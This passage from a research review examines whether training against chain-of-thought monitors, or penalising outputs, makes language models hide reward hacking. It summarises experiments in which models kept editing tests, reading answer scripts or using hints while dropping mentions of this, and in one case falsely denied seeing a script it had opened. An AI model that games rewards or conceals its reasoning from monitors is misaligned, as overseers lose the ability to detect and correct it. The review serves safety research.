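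The developer may not notice, because the monitor's alarms have fallen from 16 to 1 and the training looks almost completely successful. Outside an experiment, it is hard to tell when a model has started to hide its intent, so OpenAI urges "extreme caution" even with light pressure, although such pressure improved its models in experiments.

The worry predates today's reasoning models. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, wrote that training against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz made this an absolute rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), arguing that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the method that produced it or the technique they use to inspect that method.

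Mowshowitz adds that the rule is hard to follow, because any use of a monitor's findings to change a model puts some pressure on the reasoning. Suppose a company uses a monitor to find flawed tests and then repairs them. It will repair the flaws that the model mentions exploiting and miss the ones it exploits without mentioning, so the model will still earn reward for exploiting those. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this possibility but expected the pressure to be very slight and had found no evidence of an effect.

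### What companies say they do

An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI companies, recommends that developers avoid training the chain of thought for any purpose other than better outputs and actions. Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives evidence that supports this advice. It analyzes a small training run that put pressure on the visible reasoning and was not part of any production model. Over that run, the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose.

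Some developers of models with downloadable weights do grade reasoning. *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT*, a review of published training methods, gives two clear cases. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its chain of thought in one language, and later used a harmlessness grader that read the reasoning as well as the answer. MiniMax trained the reasoning of its M1 model heavily against a reward model that turned out to give long text higher scores, and M1 learned to exploit this. Many other developers do not say whether their graders see the reasoning.

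Companies that show reasoning to users have an extra motive to train it, since raw reasoning may contain offensive or embarrassing text. OpenAI suggests leaving the raw reasoning unrestricted and having a separate model write a summary for users. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend public disclosure, so that developers don't feel pressure to clean up the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation either way, because users who saw the text could spot and report problems.

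Korbak and colleagues also do not recommend banning the grading of reasoning. They ask developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety documents that accompany new models), and consider the scores when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability falls during training, a developer might return to an earlier saved version. They would accept a small loss of monitorability if grading the reasoning made a model dramatically better aligned with its developers' intentions. They warn that a firm commitment to preserve chains of thought in their current form could rule out safety methods that work better.

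### The monitorability tax

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in *CoT Monitoring* (2025) that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", the performance they give up by not applying strong pressure to the chain of thought. In their experiments, a little training against a monitor made the model more capable and better behaved, but further training taught it to hide its cheating. Suppose a model honestly solves 50% of its tasks when only its results are rewarded, and a penalty on its reasoning would raise that to 55%. A developer who leaves the reasoning alone gives up five percentage points to keep a monitor that works.

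OpenAI later used the same term for a different tradeoff. A small model that reasons at length can perform about as well as a large model that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor. However, it requires more computation and is slightly less capable. Answers may also take longer, which OpenAI left out of its comparison. This second tax comes from choosing a model that writes out more of its reasoning, so a developer might face it even if no grader ever reads that reasoning.

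It is uncertain whether companies will keep their models' reasoning readable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, predicted in 2025 that much longer reinforcement learning would turn chains of thought into an efficient alien language, and that reasoning in vectors would improve performance. Executives would then have to abandon readable reasoning, fall behind their competitors or agree on common limits, and he expected most to abandon it. Mowshowitz, who reprints these comments, is less sure that the technology will develop that way. He also thinks companies have selfish reasons to spend money on keeping reasoning readable, since for most important tasks a 10% gain in reliability would justify several times the computing cost. But he expects them to spend too little, because some of the benefits of a safe model go to everyone else.

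### Pressure that arrives without a grader

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted, has argued that keeping graders away from the reasoning may not be enough. In 2026 OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when graders can read the reasoning, and found that this had happened in the training of several released models. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood reviewed OpenAI's account in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. He mostly agreed that the accident was unlikely to have done much harm. But he thought two other influences could easily matter more: spillover from rewards on outputs, and training on text written by earlier models. He concluded that it would be a mistake for activists or company staff to focus too much on preventing the grading of reasoning.

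Spillover can happen because rewards on answers also change the weights that produce the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* tests this and advises developers not to assume that reasoning stays monitorable when they penalize only the output. This directly challenges Mowshowitz's rule of training only on the final output.

Text from earlier models can pass on bad habits without any reward. Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a model to imitate chains of thought, some written by its predecessors. If a predecessor had learned to leave out its real reasons, the new model may learn to do the same. Filtering the examples can add to the problem. *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT* reports that Qwen3's developers removed chains of thought that showed signs of guesswork. A model trained on the rest may still guess, but it has seen few examples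 of admitting it. The review also describes a worse case, in which a filter keeps only examples with a passing answer and clean-looking reasoning. If the tests have flaws, the filter will remove examples that mention cheating but keep those that cheat without mentioning it.

Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague, suspects that indirect pressure has already had a large effect at Anthropic, which accidentally let graders see the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for some models. He guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, and that training is largely responsible, though mostly not through the accidents. He suggests that the models don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and answering, and sometimes reason in the answer. Training that makes the answers presentable would then affect the reasoning as well.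 He also finds it plausible that the models' starting examples include cases where a model had clearly worked something out without writing it down.

This is hard for outsiders to check, and the public evidence fits more than one explanation. According to a commenter in an online discussion of *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, some people see the readable English in which Anthropic's models reason as evidence that reinforcement learning does not, by default, make reasoning drift away from ordinary language. The commenter argues instead that the models reason this way because their training put significant pressure on the chain of thought.

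Design changes are a further reason to doubt that a rule about graders is enough. A network that can carry out long calculations in vectors does not need to write them down, so the useful text could disappear even if a developer obeyed the rule perfectly. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends that, other things being equal, developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, until other methods of inspecting a model offer similar insight. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agrees that it is probably better not to train against chains of thought, but notes that a sufficiently smart deceptive model could leave its deception out of them.

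Supporters of the rule acknowledge these problems. Korbak and colleagues list indirect pressure and new architectures among the threats to monitorability, and OpenAI notes that a model may learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low rewards. They disagree with Redwood mainly about how large these effects are and which deserve attention first. Regular monitorability tests would be useful on either view, because a falling score is a warning whatever the cause.

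### Rewards meant to keep reasoning informative

If some pressure on reasoning is unavoidable, developers might try to steer it in a helpful direction. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) examines how a developer could use monitoring to argue that a system is safe. It concludes that developers may need to intervene during training to keep the reasoning monitorable, or train a second model to translate the reasoning into readable text.

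Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, make the most developed case for such an intervention. They accept that penalties can cause obfuscation but write that this "need not be inevitable". A chain of thought can improve a monitor's predictions only if it contains information about the behaviour that the prompt doesn't already give. How much it contains depends partly on how the model writes, which training can change.

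Anwar and colleagues propose a reward that is higher when the chain of thought makes the model's own output easier to predict. This differs from a penalty on bad thoughts, which a model can avoid by saying nothing. Suppose a model's reasoning describes a general sorting method, but its program only returns the three outputs that the tests expect. A grader looking for talk of cheating would find nothing to penalize. The reward for informativeness would be low, though, because someone who had read only the reasoning would have expected a different program. The model can raise this reward by writing the program it described or by describing the one it is going to write, and either would help a monitor. In another version of the paper, they propose using the same reward in a separate training stage to restore monitorability that earlier training has damaged.

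They also acknowledge that the method reduced cheating and obfuscation in their experiments without eliminating them, and that a model could in theory still use a private code. Their analysis assumes that the monitor checks for a property of the output, such as a rigged program. It may not apply to properties of the model itself, such as whether the model knows it is being tested.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a co-author of Korbak and colleagues' paper, makes a broader argument for research in this direction. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) quotes him as saying that all training applies pressure to some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. Developers now accept this for outputs but not for reasoning. He sees no fundamental reason for the distinction and thinks that what is acceptable depends on facts researchers don't yet know. John Wentworth also treats the two cases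 alike, but he argues that developers shouldn't train against detectors of bad outputs either, because this rewards bad behaviour that looks good.

The essay itself tentatively favours using some detectors in training and reserving others for evaluation, so that the developer still has a monitor the model was not trained against. This may offer less protection than it seems to, because two monitors that read the same text are likely to miss some of the same things, such as a plan the model has stopped mentioning.

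OpenAI leaves room for rewards of this kind. In the 2025 post where it advised against strong pressure, OpenAI also said it hoped future research would find ways to optimize chains of thought directly without teaching models to hide their intent. It advised waiting until researchers understood the effects better.

### The facts in dispute

Experiments can help resolve much of this disagreement. The most basic question is whether penalizing a stated intention to misbehave removes the behaviour or only the statement. OpenAI's penalized model cheated less but hid almost all of the cheating that remained. The case for grading reasoning would be much stronger if developers could reduce cheating without teaching models to hide it.

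The value of keeping graders away from the chain of thought also depends on how often rewards on answers change the reasoning. If they rarely do, this rule removes the main threat from rewards, but if they often do, a developer could follow it carefully and still lose a working monitor.

If developers leave the reasoning alone, what happens to it depends on ordinary training on correct answers. Korbak and colleagues worry that more of this training will make reasoning less readable as English, because little of the pressure on the reasoning comes from text that people wrote or judged. But OpenAI found no material decline in monitorability over two large training runs, and Xiong and colleagues describe better monitorability as a "free gift" of this kind of training. If reasoning does deteriorate under ordinary training, the case for rewarding informative reasoning becomes stronger.

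OpenAI and Mowshowitz also disagree about how much pressure is acceptable. OpenAI warned against strong pressure, while Mowshowitz would allow none. If developers knew a safe threshold, they could tell which accidents to tolerate, but finding one is difficult. Training runs at leading companies are so large that even a slight bias in a grader might add up, and Redwood Research notes that companies treat their scale as commercially sensitive.

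Anwar and colleagues' reward for informativeness uses the model's own predictions of its output, so it could score reasoning in a code only the model understands as highly as reasoning in plain English. The success of their approach therefore depends on whether models learn such codes under pressure, and whether a monitor would notice.

Finally, the answers may not carry over to other kinds of intermediate work. A memory note is the output of one step and part of the reasoning for the next, so the advice to grade outputs and leave reasoning alone does not settle whether to grade it. Latent reasoning may produce no text for a grader or monitor to read.

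## Does penalising bad reasoning stop bad behaviour?

Penalising a model for stating bad intentions can reduce both the misbehaviour and the statements. For example, suppose an honest attempt at a hard task earns 0.2 on average, a hack always earns 1, and the developer deducts 1 whenever the chain of thought mentions the hack. A hack then earns less than an honest attempt if the model mentions it, but still earns 1 if the model doesn't.

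At first the model mentions 90% of its hacks. The average hack earns a reward of 0.1, less than the 0.2 for honest work, so training makes hacking rarer. But a silent hack always earns more than a mentioned one, so training also makes mentions rarer. Once the model mentions fewer than 80% of its hacks, the average hack earns more than honest work, and training makes hacking more common again.

### A race between two changes

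Let $h$ be the share of attempts that are hacks and $m$ the share of hacks that the model mentions. The average reward and its two slopes are

$$J=h(1-m)+0.2\,(1-h),\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial h}=0.8-m,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial m}=-h.$$

The first slope changes sign at $m=0.8$, the threshold in the example. The second is negative whenever the model hacks at all, so mentioning a hack always lowers the reward. It is also proportional to $h$, because a model that rarely hacks produces few silent hacks for training to reinforce. The penalty therefore works if hacking nearly stops before mentions fall below 80%, and fails if mentions fall below 80% first.

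Which happens first depends heavily on how open the model is at the start. The table below assumes that half of the attempts at the start of training are hacks. It also assumes that training follows the exact gradient and adjusts only two numbers, the log-odds of hacking and the log-odds of mentioning a hack.

| Share of hacks mentioned at the start | Lowest level of hacking before it grows again |
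|---|---|
| 90% | 45% of attempts |
| 95% | 23% of attempts |
| 99% | about 1 attempt in 8 million |

At 90%, the penalty barely reduces hacking before hacking rises again. At 99%, a real training run would end long before hacking increased net reward again, so the penalty would have worked. Real networks have many more ways to learn not to mention hacking in their reasoning, for example from a different task, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

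Suppose honest work earns $r$, the model loses $c$ for mentioning a hack, and it mentions a share $m$ of its hacks. Hacking then earns more on average than honest work when $m<(1-r)/c$. Doubling the penalty from 1 to 2 lowers this threshold from 80% to 40%, so honest work remains the better option for longer as mentions decline. But it also doubles the advantage of a silent hack over a mentioned one, which makes mentions disappear faster. The developer could reach the same 40% threshold without increasing that advantage by keeping the penalty at 1 and making the tasks easier, so that honest work earns 0.6.

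All of this assumes the model can carry out the hack without written reasoning. Suppose instead that it needs written steps to work out the exploit, and a silent hack succeeds only 10% of the time. Silent hacks earn 0.1 on average, mentioned hacks earn even less, and honest work earns the most, regardless of what the model learns to leave out of its reasoning.

Some evidence suggests that a model has more difficulty hiding its reasoning when it needs that reasoning to solve a problem. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described a Google DeepMind experiment in which a model had to solve a difficult science problem while making its reasoning appear to be about another subject. A monitor that knew the model's answer judged whether the hidden subject was present. Without help, neither Gemini 2.0 Flash nor Gemini 2.5 Pro fooled the monitor. However, the researchers only asked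 these models to hide their reasoning, whereas training also tries many variations and reinforces the ones that escape detection.

### OpenAI's coding experiment

Researchers had reason to expect a penalty to work. A model that has just written down a plan to skip the tests is more likely to skip them, so removing the plan might prevent the act. Some safety researchers had also argued that developers should reward a model's steps as well as its results, so that it would reach the right answers for the right reasons. Ought, a research organisation, called this approach "safety by construction".

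In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether penalising bad reasoning stops bad behaviour. They first measured how much a monitor could learn from unpenalised reasoning. While OpenAI was training what was then its most advanced model, two exploits spread to nearly every coding task. The researchers could find both afterwards with a simple text search, so they had a count to check the monitor against.

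Their monitor was GPT-4o, a less capable model. It caught 95% of these hacks when it read the chain of thought and the actions, and 60% when it read only the actions. In the first case, 77% of its alarms matched the text search, compared with 81% in the second. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker monitor, caught only 12% with the same access to the reasoning. OpenAI used the alarms to find and repair faulty tasks, so the monitor was not part of the reward when it caught 95% of the hacks.

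For the penalty experiment, the researchers trained a less advanced reasoning model on the same kind of task. Each task contained a small codebase with failing tests, and the model earned its reward by making every test pass. The model could edit the tests, although it was instructed not to. The researchers counted an attempt as cheating if every test passed as submitted but at least one failed after they undid the model's changes to the tests. This count does not depend on the model's written reasoning, so it includes cheating that the monitor missed.

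One version of the model trained on test results alone. The other had to pass the tests without triggering a GPT-4o monitor that read only its chain of thought. A flagged hack therefore received no reward, like a mentioned hack in the worked example.

Without the penalty, cheating rose steadily, and the monitor caught almost all of it by the middle of training. With the penalty, the model produced honest solutions more often and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero.

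At first, the penalized model solved more tasks honestly than the unpenalized model and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through training, its cheating began to rise quickly. The worked example suggests one reason the penalty didn't prevent this. Without a penalty, the monitor caught a smaller share of the cheating early in training than later, because the model became more open about cheating as it learned to cheat. A penalty applied from the start would therefore have missed some cheating that the model didn't mention.

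Baker and colleagues also tried using the monitor to filter the output of finished models instead of as a reward. The model kept producing solutions to a task until one passed the monitor, up to a limit of 32. With this filter, the unpenalized model's rate of accepted cheating stayed low at the stage when the penalized model's rate was climbing. The filter hardly affected the penalized model, which had already learned to pass the monitor during training. However, midway through training, the unpenalized model often failed to produce an acceptable solution in 32 tries.

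In the worked example, training makes the model more likely to hack silently on its next attempt, because a silent hack gets a reward of 1 and the average honest attempt gets 0.2. A filter doesn't increase that likelihood, so filtering and rewarding can have very different effects.

The experiment is strong evidence that a penalty can cause concealment, because the comparison model trained on the same tasks and remained easy to monitor, and the researchers could check the monitor against an independent count. The experiment is weaker evidence about how much a penalty reduces misbehaviour, because the count covers only changes to the tests and misses other exploits, such as writing the expected outputs into the program. The researchers found by inspection that changing the tests was the exploit the model learned most easily. But if the penalty pushed the model towards exploits outside the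 count, cheating fell by less than the researchers measured.

The cheating was also simple. A model can edit a test without much planning, and the edit escaped notice only because the monitor could not see the model's actions. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that complex hacks may be much harder to carry out without the reasoning revealing them, but they expect this to get easier as models become able to do more work without writing it down. OpenAI has generally found chain-of-thought monitors already less effective against simple hacks that exploit superficial quirks of a grader, which need little deliberate reasoning.

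A developer with a reliable count of cheating could keep the early gains and stop training before the model began to hide its intentions. The researchers had such a count because they built the tasks around an exploit they could detect automatically. A developer training on varied, realistic tasks may have only the monitor.

### Google's training run

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the same change in a small existing run that was not set up to test concealment. Training in that run put direct pressure on the model's visible reasoning. According to the passage Cheng quotes, features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common over the run, while words related to hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

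These figures measure different things, so combining them gives only a rough estimate. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46 while mentioned hacks fell from about 89 to 80, so the whole increase would have come from silent hacks.

On the same assumption, the number of hacks the model mentioned in its reasoning fell by only about 10%, while its use of hacking vocabulary fell by 61%. The model may have described its hacks more briefly or in other words. Counting these words can therefore exaggerate how much a model hides, so developers need to check each hack against the reasoning that accompanied it.

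Google compared this run with a similar one after it had stopped the grader from seeing the reasoning. In that second run, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, since ordinary training on the tasks did not produce it. It also makes the result more relevant to commercial training than a purpose-built experiment would be, although the run was small. (The released models whose reasoning OpenAI and Anthropic graded by accident are a separate case.)

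The comparison covers only what the model wrote, so it does not establish whether the pressure increased or reduced hacking. Models often hack more as they train on flawed tasks, and the 26% rise might have been larger without the pressure. OpenAI's experiment is more informative here because its researchers compared the rate of cheating with and without the penalty. Google's result is useful in a different way because it shows partial concealment. Even at the end, the model still mentioned 63.6% of hacks in its reasoning, and a developer could easily miss the concealment because the monitor still raises many alarms.

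### The same effect in open models

Both companies ran their experiments on models and infrastructure that outsiders can't inspect. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, reproduces the effect on open models. The researchers rewarded models for succeeding at a task and for not looking suspicious to a monitor. The models learned to produce harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to hack.

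The researchers used two environments. One consists of short programming problems from a public collection called MBPP, which a model can solve honestly. In the other, called Largest Island, a model can earn the task reward only by hacking. In the worked example's terms, $r$ is zero there, so hacking earns more than honest work unless the model mentions every hack. A penalty can still discourage hacking, but it can't make honest work earn more. The programming problems are therefore the fairer test of whether a penalty leads a model back to honest solutions. Largest Island shows what can happen when a developer penalizes hacking on a task that has no honest solution.

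Anwar and colleagues report a similar pattern on MBPP with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Rewarding the model for satisfying a chain-of-thought monitor delayed hacking but did not prevent it, and the result was the same with a monitor from a different model family. Concealment therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI's model, monitor or training system.

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* also tests whether hacking can be detected inside the network after the text has stopped revealing it. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property (here, hacking) from a network's internal vectors, and applied them to the vectors computed while the model wrote its reasoning. The probes still caught a high share of the hacks after the model had learned to fool the monitor, so the penalty had removed the evidence from the text but not from the computation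 behind it.

A probe could therefore serve as a backup when chain-of-thought monitoring fails, if it raises few false alarms. But the reward in these experiments came from a monitor that read text, so the models had no direct incentive to change the internal patterns that the probes detected.

That protection may fail if developers also use the probes as penalties. *The Obfuscation Atlas* studies training against detectors that read a model's internals, in a coding environment where models naturally learn to write the expected test results into their programs. Such training could leave a model honest, but it could also teach the model to evade the detector, sometimes by changing its internal activations.

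### Whether concealment spreads to other tasks

In all of these experiments, researchers looked for concealment on the kinds of task they had used in training. A developer also needs to know whether a penalty in one part of training can make monitoring less reliable on other tasks. If a model learns only to avoid mentioning edited tests, a monitor might still catch the model giving flattering medical advice. But if the model learns a general habit of leaving out its real reasons, the monitor could fail on problems that the developer never thought to test.

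Another group of researchers tested this with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions in which the prompt leaked information favouring one option:

- In the first set, the leak was a grader's scores, which were wrong.
- In the second, a user stated a belief before asking a factual question.
- In the third, the prompt revealed a narrow set of tests that an incorrect program would pass.
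- In the fourth, the morally corrupt option benefited the user.

The instructions told the model to ignore the leaked information, but the model was rewarded for choosing the option that information favoured. A second model, the overseer, imposed a penalty if the chain of thought revealed the hack. The researchers trained models on three of the four sets, along with 800 ordinary exam questions, and tested them on the fourth. They repeated this with each set left out in turn, using four random seeds. They also tested every model on a further set, in which a user stated a false and dangerous medical belief.

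On the training tasks, the models hacked almost as often as possible, and the monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. In the clearest runs, the models also kept choosing the hacked answer on the held-out set and the medical questions, and detection stayed near zero, although no training example had penalized them for revealing that particular hack. This happened in both sizes of model. The concealment took several forms, so a monitor built to recognize one could miss the others.

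The models might have learned only to stay silent about anything inside certain formatting tags, since the leaked information always appeared between the same tags in training. To test this, the researchers put the information in ordinary prose and tested the larger model again. Concealment carried over less strongly. It appeared when they had left out the leaked scores or the code questions, but not when they had left out the stated beliefs, and the result for the morally corrupt options also departed from the pattern. This suggests that the models had learned something about the content of the hacks, but that the formatting accounted for part of the effect.

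The evidence shows that concealment can spread, but it does not give a reliable rate. The published curves are the clearest examples from four runs, so a typical run may show a weaker effect. Because the reward favoured hacking by design, the experiment can't show whether a penalty would lead a model back to honest work. A model can also copy a leaked answer without any written reasoning, so the result may not extend to misbehaviour that takes many steps to plan.

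Penalising only the visible summary, not the chain of thought, also led to concealment on new tasks. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* had already found that penalising outputs can cause concealment on the training tasks.

### Why some penalties work better than others

OpenAI could have built a much better monitor than GPT-4o with a simple prompt. Its researchers used the first prompt they tried and did not train the monitor for the task. But a better monitor may not solve the problem, because one that is accurate at first can become much less accurate once a model trains against it.

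Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) separated these two properties in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could hack by overwriting the tests, and ran each setup with ten random seeds. The model wrote no chain of thought, so their monitors used its answers or its internal vectors. The results therefore concern how penalties affect behaviour, not whether reasoning stays informative.

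One study compared realistic monitors with artificial ones that had access to the correct verdict but gave the wrong one at random some of the time. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than realistic monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. The artificial monitors suppressed hacking more reliably and left the model better at the task.

The difference is whether the monitor's errors are random or systematic. A model can't learn to exploit random errors, so the share of hacks that escape detection stays the same. In the worked example, this would be like fixing $m$ at 0.9, which keeps the average hack at 0.1 and honest work ahead. A realistic monitor makes systematic errors, and training can increase the share of hacks that benefit from them.

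Wong and colleagues did a similar calculation for their own rewards. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, the average reward was about 0.8 for a hack and about 1.25 for an honest attempt, even though most honest attempts failed. The 1.25 is based on the model's success rate of about 35% when hacking usually took hold, and it includes penalties for honest solutions that the monitor wrongly flagged.

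Their other findings also fit the arithmetic of the example. Adding easier problems reduced hacking both with and without a monitor, as expected if honest attempts then earned more reward. Monitors that intervened more often or imposed larger penalties suppressed hacking better, but models were also more likely to learn to evade them. More capable judges lost less of their accuracy during training. Letting a judge reason before its verdict helped one model and hurt another.

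Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to two other tasks. In one, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, and in the other by adding false facts to a biography. Some of their improved designs reduced hacking to where it was before training. This lends some support to the suggestion in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* that developers may be able to train safely against detectors that are strong and varied enough.

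A low rate of hacking does not prove that a detector still works. In one test, Wong and colleagues trained a probe on the outputs of three earlier runs in the programming environment, then used it to penalize hacking in new runs. When they repeated the three original runs with this penalty, hacking never became common, and the model's internal vectors did not shift in a way that evaded the probe. In seven runs with new seeds, the probe again suppressed hacking, but the vectors did shift, lowering the probe's scores by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. That drop was at least as large as the 0.24 drop in runs with a less specialized probe, most of which ended in hacking.

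## Does a penalty on the answer alone change the reasoning?

A developer can penalize a model for admitting in its answers that it cheated, without letting any grader see the chain of thought. In experiments on small models, such penalties made admissions rarer in both the answers and the reasoning, but the models kept cheating. A rule against grading the reasoning therefore doesn't fully protect it. The size of this effect in commercial training is much less clear.

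### How the penalty spreads

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, ICLR 2026) describes two ways that penalizing only the answer can change the reasoning. One is parametric spillover. Because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, training a model to write safe-looking answers may teach it to make everything it writes look safe.

Conditional spillover happens because the answer depends on the reasoning written before it. Reasoning that mentions cheating tends to lead to an answer that mentions it too. Suppose every attempt cheats successfully and earns a reward of 1, and the developer deducts 1 if the answer mentions the cheating. If 60% of answers mention it when the reasoning does, and 10% when the reasoning doesn't, then attempts whose reasoning mentions the cheating earn 0.4 on average, while the others earn 0.9. Training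 therefore reinforces reasoning that doesn't mention the cheating, even though no grader has read the reasoning.

The pressure in this example can fade if the model learns to leave cheating out of its answers regardless of what it wrote beforehand. The 60% then falls towards 10%, and both kinds of reasoning earn about the same reward. But the reward then does nothing to restore any openness the model has already lost.

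### Three tests

Drori and colleagues trained models with a reward for the correct answer and a penalty for a property of the output. They measured how often that property appeared in the chain of thought, which never affected the reward. Their summary, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, reports averages over ten runs.

In one test, Qwen3-8B had to solve a puzzle and submit its answer by running a script that checked it. The researchers had randomized the answer, so the only reliable way to pass was to read the answer in the script. They tried two penalties, one for using the word "verifier" (the prompt's name for the script) and one for anything a language-model judge considered a mention of reading the script. Under both, the model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but its chain of thought mentioned reading the script less often.

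Another test gave Qwen3-4B questions with randomized answers, along with a hint that revealed the answer, such as a professor's opinion. The model could score well only by using the hint. When the researchers penalized outputs that mentioned the hint, the model also mentioned it much less often in its chain of thought, but kept using it.

In the third test, Qwen-14B had to factor the derivative of a polynomial and was penalized if its output contained the derivative in expanded form. For $(x-1)^2(x+2)$, a simpler case than those in the test, a solver can multiply everything out, differentiate to get $3x^2-3$, and factor that as $3(x-1)(x+1)$. The product rule gives the same factors without the expanded form. The penalty made the expanded form disappear from the chain of thought.

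A reader objected that this was not obfuscation, because the penalized behaviour was writing the expanded form and the model had stopped writing it. One of the researchers agreed, and called the result a big change in the kind of reasoning the model does. So the evidence that models conceal something they still do comes from the other two tests.

### Keeping the penalty off the reasoning

Each mechanism has its own remedy. To counter parametric spillover, the researchers used one model, the "mind", to write the chain of thought and another, the "face", to write the answer. Kokotajlo had proposed this arrangement earlier. Training the face to write presentable answers then doesn't change the mind's weights.

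Two models don't stop conditional spillover, because the mind still earns more when its reasoning leads the face to a clean answer. The remedy for that is reward targeting, which removes the penalty from the part of the update that concerns the reasoning. If $R_{\text{task}}$ is the reward for a correct answer and $P$ is the penalty (a negative number), the update for one attempt becomes

$$R_{\text{task}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+(R_{\text{task}}+P)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z).$$

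Ordinary training would multiply both terms by $R_{\text{task}}+P$. If the penalty applied only to the answer tokens, open and silent reasoning in the earlier example would both be worth 1.

Using both remedies together eliminated spillover in the script test, and the training reward stayed high. In the polynomial test, most of the expanded derivatives returned to the chain of thought, with no loss of reward. In the hint test, the combination kept mentions of the hint at about the level of unpenalized training, but the training reward fell almost to zero. Either remedy alone also preserved the mentions, with some loss of reward.

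The paper's abstract describes the remedies as a Pareto improvement, which would mean they increase monitorability without reducing performance. In their summary, the researchers claim this for two of the three settings. Some loss of performance is expected, because reward targeting deliberately ignores part of what would raise the total reward. A model trained this way must learn to write a clean answer after reasoning that openly discusses the hint, which is harder than writing one after reasoning that never mentions it.

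Running two models also takes more computation. The researchers put the upper limit at twice the usual amount, and their first, unoptimized version took 30% longer in the one setting they timed. A smaller model could serve as the face, since its task is easier.

### Objections to the first experiments

The same researchers, Marks, Drori and colleagues, had published a preliminary version in July 2025, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*. In it, Qwen3-4B answered puzzles about which objects set off a detector, and lost reward for using the word "detector" in its answer. The word could disappear entirely from the chain of thought as well. In a second setting, the correct answer was available only in the checking script, and a penalty on the phrase "ground truth" almost eliminated it from the reasoning, where the model usually wrote "answer" instead.

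Changes like that are weak evidence of concealment, because training may have made one phrase less likely everywhere. The researchers therefore also used a judge, GPT-4.1-mini, that penalized any mention of reading the script. Early in training, the chain of thought mentioned reading it. Later, the model wrote another attempt at the puzzle instead. In most attempts, it also claimed in its output that it couldn't see the script, even though it opened the script in the same turn.

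Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind listed several reservations in a comment on the note. The hack was easy and needed little or no reasoning. There was only one task, so the model could learn tricks specific to it. The researchers had designed the reward to cause obfuscation and made the task impossible to solve honestly. Even so, the judge's penalty, when applied to the chain of thought, fell only from about 0.32 to 0.13, and the pass rate was 11 percentage points lower. Shah suggested that such rewards might make a model uncompetitive, or might actually be reducing the bad behaviour.

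The pass rates help separate those two readings, because a model could pass reliably only by cheating. The rate was 93.8% without the penalty and 82.6% with it, so cheating was about 12% less common. The judge's score for the reasoning fell by about 59%, so most of that fall reflects cheating that the model still did but no longer mentioned. In one penalized run with four times as many training episodes, the judge's score dropped to 0.05 and the pass rate was 87%. This suggests that the loss of performance may be partly temporary, although it is only one run and the paper reports no equally long run without the penalty.

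The later paper answers some of this. Spillover appeared in new environments and in larger models, and in the script test the model kept submitting correct answers. The researchers also say that they did not have to adjust their environments or penalties to get the effect. However, each model still trained on one kind of task. The held-out tasks described in the previous section provide better evidence on that point. One model was penalized only for what its summaries revealed and had never trained on medical questions, yet it feigned uncertainty about basic first aid for burns and then endorsed a user's mistaken belief in essential oils.

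The objection about easy hacks still applies. Reading an answer from a file or copying a hint takes almost no thought, and Drori and colleagues accept that their models mostly left out reasoning they didn't need to write. It is uncertain whether spillover would also occur with harder misbehaviour. Bürger and colleagues argue that dividing reasoning into necessary and unnecessary is too coarse. They distinguished four levels of necessity and found monitoring failures at the lowest three, though they did not study penalties on outputs.

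The paper also doesn't show how much spillover ordinary training causes. All its models are Qwen models with at most 14 billion parameters. One commenter on the earlier note expected less spillover in models that distinguish more sharply between reasoning and answering, and guessed that a model as small as Qwen3-4B might hardly distinguish the two. Drori and colleagues recommend that leading developers run the same tests on their own models and explain how they dealt with spillover whenever they rely on chain-of-thought monitoring to argue that a model is safe.

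### Decisions whose real basis never appears

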